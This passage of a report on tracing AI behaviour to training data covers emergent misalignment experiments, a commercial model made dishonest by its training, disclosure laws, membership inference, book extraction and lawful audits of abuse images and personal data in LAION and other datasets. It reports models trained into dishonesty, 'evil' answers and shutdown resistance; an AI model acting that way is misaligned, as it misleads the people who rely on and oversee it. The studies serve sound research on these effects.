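| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always answering "resisting shutdown" | 67% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did a little better than chance on both measures. Scores in the first column are inflated for anyone who often answered "resisting shutdown", since 67% of the datasets produced that behaviour. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would have scored higher than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited, because it usually gave this answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The second column is therefore a better guide to how much each learned from the data, and the model's advantage is still large there.

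The test was easier than a critic's usual task because participants chose from a list of eight behaviours. It was harder because they spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and because the search had favoured datasets whose effects AI judges failed to predict. The results therefore don't show that experts would do as badly on an ordinary dataset. However, participants did worst on the datasets that looked most natural. Among datasets that the AI judges found equally surprising, participants scored 22 points above chance on the least natural ones and only 7 points above on the most natural.

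The datasets are also artificial and much smaller than the ones that companies use, and many of their effects are modest. Still, with this many datasets, the earlier cases are unlikely to have been coincidences.

### A case from a commercial model

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, a model it sold to the public, in business skills and in resisting hostile AI agents. It later discovered that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", according to section 6.2.5 of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 had behaved badly in a test by the company Andon Labs, in which the model manages a simulated shop, while its successor, Opus 4.8, did not.

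Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8, which did not show the same misbehaviour but made less money because it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The same training seems to have produced both the misbehaviour and the useful skills that Anthropic wanted.

Ye and colleagues describe the source as a dataset, but Anthropic refers to "training environments". In a training environment, a model typically attempts a task and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the training data is therefore the model's own attempts, which don't exist until training begins. A reader could examine the tasks and scoring rules beforehand, but would have to guess which strategies the model would discover.

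Outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is, because this part of the system card gives no figures and doesn't explain how Anthropic made the discovery. The two models differ in other ways, so the improvement in Opus 4.8 doesn't prove that this training caused the problem.

Later training can also cancel the effect of earlier training in a commercial model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on about 3,000 documents designed to encourage compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the advantage was gone. Someone who read only the 3,000 documents would expect the finished model to be more compassionate than it was.

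### Can anyone predict these effects?

One reply is that these effects only look mysterious because people read the data without considering how the model represents it. Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is an ordinary case of generalisation, in which training affects some prompts more than others depending on how close they are to the training data. They calculate, before any fine-tuning,

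distance = 1 − cos(activations for a new prompt, average activations for the training prompts)

The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. Li and colleagues measured this distance for 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or bad advice, and had GPT-5.4 rate how "evil" the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between rating and distance averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more "evil" answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

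This is progress, but the figure of −0.73 overstates how well the method predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the results over groups of up to 20 prompts. The method also can't show whether a dataset is harmful. It can only predict where the damage will appear once someone knows or suspects that there will be some. The distance depends only on the prompts, so a dataset of bad medical advice and one that answers the same questions well would get identical distances. Yet Domingues and colleagues' control models, which were trained on the same prompts with good answers, barely misbehaved.

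Li and colleagues' other results show that a critic who reads training examples only for their content can miss the effect of their format. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the meaning the same. Across the models and datasets they tried, changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

They also found no single direction in the activations that corresponds to misalignment in general. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. A screening tool built from one known case could therefore fail on a different one.

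Another reply is that an AI model can read the data better than people can. GPT-5.6 Sol's results support this, but larger models were not always better at the task. For 20% of the datasets in Ye and colleagues' full collection, all three AI readers failed to pick the intended behaviour from the list of eight, although some may have picked another behaviour that the dataset produced.

The effects that these AI readers find hardest to predict seem to depend more on the particular model, so the data alone may not explain some of them. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on every dataset. Effects that the AI readers had predicted correctly appeared in all five models 84% of the time, compared with 53% for effects that none of them had predicted correctly.

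The number lists are an extreme case of this, but the right model can help reveal the traits they transmit. Blank and colleagues found that adding a steering vector to a model usually made it better at predicting text that the same model had written under the corresponding instruction, even when the text was only numbers. OLMo's vectors, however, made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen. A critic who has the model that wrote the lists and suspects a preference for cats could use this as a test. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a method that recovers the teacher's trait from the data by searching for a suitable prompt, and presents another that identifies the trait from changes in the student's parameters, without using the data.

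These results support the claim that the effects are predictable in principle. But most of the successful predictions use the model's activations or parameters as well as the data, so they don't show that reading the data is enough.

For a small dataset, it may be simpler to fine-tune a small model on it and test how the model behaves. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% of the effects also appeared in one with 14 billion. That figure covers only effects that the small model had shown, so a trial run could miss effects that appear only in larger models. It can also miss any behaviour that nobody thinks to test for. Someone who had fine-tuned a model on insecure code and tested only its programming would not have found the advice about electrocution.

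## What can be learned when the developer does not release the data

Searching a corpus, scoring its documents and retraining without some of them all require the training data, which the developers of the best-known chatbots and image generators do not release. An outsider can still read what the developer discloses, and may learn more if a court orders the developer to give access to its files. Otherwise, the outsider has to infer what was in the data from the model's behaviour, or from another model whose data is public. The evidence gets weaker in roughly that order. Most of it concerns whether something is in the data, not whether it caused an output.

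### What developers disclose

Because LAION's links and captions are public, Taylor and colleagues could count where the images used to train the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion came from. About 36% came from 25 web domains, mostly shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, the model card mentions only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data", so nobody outside the company can repeat the count. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the lawsuits and criticism over LAION made developers more cautious about naming their data.

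Some questions remain even when the dataset is named. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Jason Schultz searched 40 million LAION images for the word "copyright" and found many copyright claims that were wrong or out of date. One caption credited a Peter Frampton album cover to Ticketmaster, but the photographer holds the rights.

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who has put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must name the large public datasets they used, the crawlers that collected web pages for them, and the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is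 higher.

The summary leaves out a lot by design. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) doesn't require developers to list individual works or give the proportions of the data mix, and they report the amount of data only by choosing one of three very broad ranges. They need to reveal little about licensed data, and they can describe private third-party datasets in general terms unless those datasets are publicly known. Text that a model looks up while answering is also exempt, although the Commission acknowledges that such text may significantly influence outputs.

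In the Ostrey Bridge case, the tourist board's website would be on the list only if it were among the largest tenth of the scraped domains. Even then, a critic could not tell which of its pages the developer had kept, or whether they gave the year as 1931. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

For the first few months, the large developers published no summaries. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They graded the four summaries they could find, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, against 242 criteria. Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored 92.9% for transparency and Phi-4 scored 33.3%. Microsoft had answered a question about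 whether it trained Phi-4 on public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one. The transparency grade reflects how clear, complete and correct a summary is, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find it and understand it well enough to act on it.

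| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

A good grade means that the developer filled in the template well, but a critic may not learn much from that. Bria AI's image model got a B+ and an A partly because Bria used only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data.

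The poorer summaries omit details that would help trace an output. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without specifying the version. Each version covers a different period, so a critic can't look up which pages the developer had. None of the developers had listed the websites they scraped, although the template asks for them. Google used one document for whole families of models, and Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which leaves the date of the rest unknown.

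Even a complete list of sources would not show how the developer chose from them. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that transparency mandates won't make companies accountable while the practices and reasons behind the datasets stay hidden. For example, a summary could accurately name LAION as a source without mentioning the aesthetic filter that selected the images. Taylor and colleagues could trace that filter's origins only because records of its development were public.

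California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since January 2022. Developers' disclosures must address 12 topics, including where their datasets came from, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when they were collected. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on one of their drawings may learn only the name of a source and a range of dates. OpenAI's disclosure describes the data for all its systems together, in broad groups such as public material and data from partners, so readers can't use it to explain why two OpenAI models behave differently.

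xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law before it took effect. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI in the meantime, because the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, so the law still applies.

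Voluntary disclosure had been getting worse before these laws. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford-led project that scores AI companies out of 100, found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may be due to new questions about data and to companies such as DeepSeek and xAI being scored for the first time. But that can't explain all the changes in ranking among the six companies scored every year. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Meta fell from first of the six in 2023 to fifth in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to sixth.

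### Inspection under a court order

Under strict conditions, plaintiffs in copyright cases have seen far more of the training data than any disclosure law requires developers to release. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which book authors brought in California, the two sides agreed in 2024 that the plaintiffs' representatives could examine training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection, after signing a non-disclosure agreement. They could take limited notes, but could not copy the data or bring in phones or cameras.

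The *New York Times* and other newspapers suing OpenAI in New York had to search its training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024 their lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the results on one machine. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or some of the file names, so the lawyers could no longer use them to show where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles. OpenAI replied that a change the newspapers had requested caused the problem, and that probably no files were lost.

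Inspecting the data during a lawsuit can prove that a work is in the files, how many copies there are and where the developer got them. The public usually learns only what the judge or the parties put on the open record. Much became public in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the judge wrote in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned printed ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

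Authors can check whether that settlement covers their books by consulting its list, which contains books that Anthropic downloaded. The judge described a large central library from which Anthropic selected books for training. Anthropic kept some pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them. An author whose book is listed therefore knows that Anthropic had a copy, but not whether any particular Claude model was trained on it.

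Finding a work in the training set also doesn't show what it did to the model. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, Meta had clearly trained its Llama models on the plaintiffs' books. Yet its expert could not get more than about 50 words of any book out of the models, even with prompts designed to extract the text. The lawyers in these cases were looking for copying, so they had little reason to run the retraining experiments that would show an effect on other outputs.

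### Long passages that a model reproduces

When a model reproduces a long passage word for word, its training data almost certainly contained that passage. Suppose that a model which has never seen a certain novel gives each correct next token a probability of 0.25 on average, which is generous for fiction. The probability that it produces a given run of 50 tokens by chance is then

0.25⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁰

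A critic can rule out coincidence from a single clear case of a model reproducing text, without knowing anything else about the data. The main precaution is to check that the model isn't copying the text from the user's prompt or a web page it has just looked up.

A Munich court used this reasoning in November 2025, in a case GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had brought against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The court found that the lyrics were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have reproduced by chance, and that the models had memorised them. Whether memorised text legally counts as a copy is a separate question. In the same month, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion itself was not an infringing copy of the photographs used in its training.

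Models memorise some books far more than others. Cooper and colleagues measured how likely several models were to reproduce short passages exactly in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing 50-token passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta. For an older Llama model of similar size, the Harry Potter figure was only 4.4%.

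The difference probably reflects how often each text appears in the data. Fans and reviewers quote Harry Potter all over the web, while *Sandman Slim* may occur only once or twice. A reproduced paragraph from a famous book is therefore weak evidence that the developer had a copy, because the model could have learned the paragraph from quotations. A passage that hardly anyone has quoted, or long stretches from every part of a book, would be much stronger evidence.

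Commercial models can reproduce whole books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., January 2026) tested four of them on the first Harry Potter book and recovered 95.8% of it almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low figure doesn't mean that OpenAI used the book less. Companies train their models not to recite copyrighted text and may also filter the outputs, so a model can contain a passage that outsiders never see.

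Failure to reproduce a text is therefore very weak evidence that it was missing from the training set. A successful reproduction is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data and that learning from it caused the output, since a model is very unlikely to produce 50 exact tokens of an obscure novel without having learned from some copy of it. This doesn't show what caused the model's other outputs. For example, a chatbot that can recite Harry Potter may give gloomy advice for unrelated reasons.

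### Testing whether a model saw a particular text

Most training texts leave no visible trace, but a model tends to predict them slightly better than similar texts it wasn't trained on. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a text was in the training set. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text and classifies it as training data if the loss is below some threshold.

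The trouble is that some texts are easy to predict anyway. A page of standard legal wording could have a low loss even if the model had never seen that page. A better test compares how likely the observed loss would be in each case:

Λ = P(this loss, if the text was in the training set) / P(this loss, if it was not)

To estimate the two probabilities, an investigator trains several smaller models with the text and several without it. Suppose the loss on a page averages 2.00 when the page is in the training set and 2.05 when it isn't, and is normally distributed in both cases with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the model being investigated has a loss of 1.95 on the page, Λ is about 4.5. If only one in 100 such pages was in the training set, this ratio raises the probability that the page was included from 1% to about 4%.

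Someone who tests many pages will want few false alarms. In this example, a threshold of about 1.93 flags only 1% of the pages that were not in the training set, but also only 9% of the pages that were. The table shows the results for a publisher who tests 10,000 pages.

| Pages actually in the training set | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged pages that were in the training set |
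|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 99 | About 1 in 12 |
| 1,000 | 92 | 90 | About half |
| 5,000 | 462 | 50 | About 9 in 10 |

The probability that a flagged page was in the training set depends on how many of the tested pages the developer used, which is usually what the publisher wants to find out. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore doesn't make it 99% certain that a flagged page was in the training set.

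The example also makes the test look better than it is. In it, a random page from the training set has a lower loss than a random page from outside it 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Hayes and colleagues trained many comparison models and still got below 70% in realistic conditions (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). An outsider testing a commercial model can't train such comparison models properly without knowing the rest of the training data.

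Simpler tests do worse. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and found that most were barely better than guessing. A large model is trained on most texts only once or a few times, among billions of others, so training on any one text changes the model's loss on it very little. It is also unclear what counts as being in the training set. If a developer had removed the tourist board's page about the Ostrey Bridge but kept the four copies, the model would predict the page just as well.

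Some published tests have seemed much more accurate, often because of how researchers chose the texts for comparison. They took pages written after the model's training data ended, so that the model can't have seen them. Such pages also differ from older ones in other ways, such as mentioning recent events. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, sorted the texts in several of these benchmarks without using the model, and did better than the published tests. A critic who reads that a test is highly accurate should ask whether the two groups of texts could be told apart by their dates or topics.

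This makes it hard to use membership inference as proof. The 1% in the table is an assumption made for the example. Measuring it for a real model requires texts that are just like the disputed ones but certainly weren't in the training set, and outsiders rarely have any.

Publishers can make it possible to test whether a model learned from their future texts by planting something random in them. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random 12-digit numbers, picks one at random and prints it on its web pages. If a later model was not trained on those pages or copies of them, the printed number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss of the 1,000. If it does have the lowest loss, that is evidence that the model learned from the pages or copies of them. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) recommends tests of this kind.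 But the method can't help with pages that a developer has already collected, and many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate the loss.

### A fully open model as a stand-in

A critic who can't inspect a closed model's data can look for the same behaviour in a fully open model such as OLMo. If OLMo also gives 1931 as the year the Ostrey Bridge opened, the critic can search its corpus, find the tourist board's page and the four copies, and perhaps retrain a small model without them. This can show that such pages are on the web, that they passed one developer's filters, and that they are enough to cause the error in a model.

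Finding likely sources for an output in OLMo's open corpus can't show that a closed model learned from them. Two developers may start from the same web archive and keep different parts of it. The closed model may also have learned from licensed books, users' conversations or the output of other models, none of which is in OLMo's corpus. Its developer may have altered the prompt without the user's knowledge, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2. Paulo and colleagues found that influence rankings transferred only partly from one model to another, so even models trained on identical examples can depend on them differently.

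How much a stand-in can show also depends on the kind of output. If both models give the same wrong year for an obscure bridge, that suggests a shared source, but they could easily have learned to be polite or to prefer certain names in different ways.

The critic can also ask the closed model about other bridges that the tourist board misdates. This requires only a list of questions, and the answers are better evidence about the closed model than any number of experiments on OLMo. If the model dates all of these bridges correctly, the board is an unlikely source of the original error.

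An open model used as a stand-in can also help to reject an explanation. Suppose someone claims that five web pages are enough to make any large model give the wrong year. If several large open models trained on those pages give the correct year, 1934, the claim is false as stated, although the closed model might still have got the error from those pages.

### The arguments for secrecy and for access

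Developers' most common reason for secrecy is competition. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Finding good data takes time and money, and xAI says that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of its sources. The argument is strongest for the mix of sources and the filtering methods, which a rival could copy directly. It is much weaker for which version of Common Crawl a developer used, since competitors can download every version. California's lawyers object that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret that the law would force it to publish.

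Developers also withhold training data to avoid lawsuits, though they seldom say so plainly. A developer that names a collection of pirated books among its sources gives the books' authors grounds to sue. That is a good reason for the company to stay silent, but hardly one that a legislator should accept, because the EU summary is explicitly meant to help people enforce their rights. Such secrecy also puts more open developers at a disadvantage. LAION published its data and attracted lawsuits and years of criticism, while developers who published nothing were harder to accuse of anything specific.

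Privacy and security are better arguments against releasing a whole corpus. Web pages contain names, addresses and medical details, and a searchable copy would make these easier to find, even after the pages' owners had deleted the originals. Users' conversations with a chatbot are even more sensitive. A detailed list of sources could also help someone plant misleading text where the next model will learn from it. But these risks don't prevent a developer from publishing totals, dates and the names of large datasets, or from letting a trusted person inspect the corpus.

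Supporters of disclosure argue that the public can't judge a product without knowing how its makers built it. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its brief to the appeals court, describes the large developers as gatekeepers of information about their own systems and argues that transparency laws help people make informed choices. The Commission adds that researchers need the information to study a model's limitations, and that businesses need it to judge whether the data is diverse enough for their customers. These are good reasons to publish summaries, but the present ones are nearly useless to someone trying to explain one puzzling output, and somewhat longer ones would be too.

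Access for vetted auditors would help more. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need information about how a developer built a system, including its data, and that physical, technical and legal safeguards can keep the risk of leaks low. The inspections in the copyright cases show that such access is practical, if slow. EU law also has a precedent in the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from the largest online platforms to study the risks those platforms pose, though it doesn't extend to AI developers' training sets.

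The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to record where their data came from and how they filtered it, and to give the Commission these records on request. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But it has said it will not check whether a developer used a particular work, so it won't trace individual outputs to training data.

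An auditor could answer many of a critic's questions without revealing any of the data. In the bridge case, the auditor could search the closed corpus for pages containing both "Ostrey Bridge" and "1931" and report how many there were, how many websites they came from, and at what stage of training they were used. If there were none, the critic could stop blaming the tourist board. If there were five, the developer could fine-tune a small model on those pages, or train one without them, while the auditor watched. The critic would have to take the auditor's word for the results, so it would matter a great deal who chose and paid the auditor.

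## Unsafe and illegal material in training data, and how to inspect it lawfully

An auditor with access to a company's training data, or a critic who downloads an open dataset, may come across files that are illegal to possess. Opening documents and viewing images, normally good practice when inspecting data, can then be a crime. The inspection methods an investigator can lawfully use depend on the type of material.

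| Material | What the law mainly restricts | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Possessing or viewing it at all | Comparison with lists of known images, through an authorised body |
| Private records and passwords | Collecting and using personal data, or logging in as someone else | Automated search, then small samples on a secure machine |
| Copyrighted works | Copying and distribution | Ordinary reading, with care over copies |
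| Hateful or dangerous content | Usually nothing, if the critic only holds it | Ordinary reading, with care over what to publish |

The rules vary by jurisdiction. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) explains that EU law protects personal data even on a public web page, while California law exempts much of what people have made public themselves. In Britain, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse, which can include academic research.

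Passwords need particular care because trying one may count as unauthorised access. The company Truffle Security reported in 2025 that one Common Crawl archive contained almost 12,000 working passwords and access keys. A critic can count strings that look like keys and warn their owners without testing any of the strings.

### The first audit of LAION

The best-documented case is LAION's collections of captioned web images. After LAION released the first, LAION-400M, in 2021, users of its CLIP-based search tool complained that harmless searches returned pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, got the same result when they searched for words such as "Asian" and "Aunty", and some of the pictures showed rape.

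The search tool might have exaggerated the problem, so the researchers also searched the captions of all 414 million entries. They took every entry whose caption contained a certain word, then checked its caption and web address for terms such as "porn" and "sex". LAION had already labelled each picture by how likely it was to be explicit.

| Word in the caption | Entries | Entries with a sexual term | Share of those that LAION had labelled "unlikely" to be explicit |
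|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 79% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 38% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 59% |

Birhane and colleagues conclude that LAION's labels were unreliable, but their list of terms included "hot", which also occurs inside "photo" and "hotel". They describe only a simple check for whether a term was present. If that check counted parts of words, many of the entries it matched were harmless, and LAION's labels may have been right about them. The pictures they found still prove that the dataset contained pornography, but the percentages are a poor guide to how much.

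A later audit, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), covered LAION-400M and the English part of its successor, LAION-5B. According to Taylor and colleagues, its main finding was frequent hate speech in the captions. The audit also notes that nearly 30% of the English part, about 700 million entries, are duplicates, which a model is more likely to memorise.

### Stanford's search for abuse images

LAION's leaders knew in 2021 that their data might contain images of child sexual abuse, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Nobody had measured the problem, partly because most people may not legally look for such images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found a way to do it without viewing any. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, examined LAION-5B,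 which has 5.85 billion entries and supplied the training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.)

LAION-5B consists of links, captions and other details, without the pictures themselves. Thiel described the procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

1. The team selected the entries that seemed most likely to be illegal, using LAION's own labels.
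2. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched each picture and compared it with known abuse images. The pictures never reached Stanford's computers.
3. They sent the links that matched to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff were allowed to view the images and could rule out mistakes.
4. They looked for entries with embeddings similar to those of the confirmed images, and sent these to PhotoDNA too.
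5. To find images that were on no list, they ran a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn in a temporary cloud system. The Canadian centre checked the top results.
6. They compared the dataset's stored fingerprints with a list from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of abuse images.

The team had to be selective because PhotoDNA accepts only five links a second by default. Checking every entry at that speed would have taken 37 years.

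The study found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, and considered the result "a significant undercount". About 30% of the links they tried were already dead. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what they found.

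### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION (2023) took its datasets offline on 19 December, the day before Stanford published the study. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, since an earlier warning would have let LAION act sooner.

On 30 August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) says it obtained 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and another 3,114 from Thiel. It had already calculated fingerprints of its own pictures in early 2023, to stop attackers from substituting other images, so it could compare the two sets without anyone opening a link.

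The three sources produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches, or 2,861 in total. Some entries matched more than one list, so LAION removed 2,236 links. It calls this figure a "strict upper bound" because many of the links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands.

The figure is an upper bound only for working links to images that were on these lists by July 2024 and matched exactly. It doesn't cover altered copies or images that no organisation had yet identified. Thiel's guess covers those too, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. If Thiel was multiplying the 1,008 confirmed images, the guess comes to between 2,000 and 5,000 images.

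### What hash matching misses

Stanford and LAION both relied on hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint, or hash, with those of known illegal files. An exact hash such as MD5, which LAION used, gives almost no false matches, but it changes completely if anyone resizes the picture or saves it again, so it misses every altered copy. A perceptual hash such as PhotoDNA stays similar after small changes, so whoever runs the scan has to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match.

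Suppose that each fingerprint is a string of 64 ones and zeros, and that two fingerprints match if they differ in at most t places. If unrelated pictures had random fingerprints, a scan of N innocent pictures against a list of M known images would produce about this many false matches:

N × M × (number of ways to change at most t places) / 2⁶⁴

Checking a billion pictures against a list of 14 million would produce about 6,300 false matches at a threshold of t = 5, 63,000 at t = 6 and 535,000 at t = 7 if fingerprints were random. Real fingerprints aren't, so the actual numbers will differ, but a slightly more lenient threshold can produce many more false matches.

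Matching images against a list can't find an image that isn't on it, whatever the threshold. A classifier like Thorn's can flag new images, but it makes mistakes, and someone with legal authority has to check its results.

### Links and files

Whether a dataset contains links or files affects both what an audit can find and who possesses the illegal images. LAION-5B's table contains links, so a person who downloads it has no pictures until they follow those links to build a training set, which saves billions of them. According to 404 Media, the Stanford study concluded that anyone who had done this by late 2023 possessed thousands of illegal images. Thiel told Hendrix that the law was written for people who collect such images intentionally, and that nobody was sure how it applied to a thousand illegal images among almost six billion.

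Links also stop working. DataComp CommonPool, a later collection of 12.8 billion links and captions, included only pictures that its makers could download in early 2023. When Hong and colleagues tried to download a random sample of 12.8 million in April 2025, 21.4% failed. An audit can therefore miss pictures that an earlier model learned from, and two developers who download the same dataset at different times get different training data.

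*LAION-5B* (2022) presents the use of links as a protection for privacy. People who find their own data can ask the hosting website to delete it, and it will then be "automatically removed from LAION-5B". The removal affects only future downloads. Hong and colleagues also found the same document, containing a US Social Security number, on two hosting sites, so deleting one copy would have left the other.

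### Abuse images in a dataset of files

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to develop tools for detecting nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025) reports that it contains nearly 680 known or suspected abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 show victims the authorities have identified or already knew of. The 680 images are about one in 1,000, compared with one link in 2.6 million for the 2,236 matches in LAION. The higher rate isn't surprising, because NudeNet drew partly on pornography sites.

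The website Academic Torrents had offered the dataset since June 2019, and the images stayed there until the Canadian centre sent a removal notice. Everyone who had downloaded the full dataset by then had the images. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier. The dataset may contain more abuse images than the centre found, because the centre looked only for images it already knew.

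### Private records in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues could inspect CommonPool more directly, because personal records are usually legal to view. They extracted the text from the pictures in their sample, used Microsoft's Presidio software to look for names, card numbers and similar details, and checked the results by hand. Presidio often mislabelled random digits as identity or account numbers, but the sample contained images of real credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

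To estimate the total, they searched a thousandth of the dataset for CVs. They found 805 legible ones that didn't look fake, and confirmed the person's identity for 168 of them by matching at least three details with an online profile or news story. This suggests that the full dataset contains about 168,000 CVs whose owners could be confirmed in this way, with a 95% confidence interval from 136,000 to 200,000. The lower figure is probably too low, since the search was mostly limited to English and many real people have no public profile.

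CommonPool's makers had tried to protect people by detecting and blurring faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 pictures and found 854 with human faces where the original detector had found none. That implies at least 100 million such pictures in the whole dataset. Most of the faces were tiny, so many of these people would be hard to recognise.

The audit shows what is in CommonPool but not whether any model can reveal it. Hong and colleagues stored the data on a secure server and changed the details in their published examples so nobody could find the people by searching.

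### AI companies' own reports

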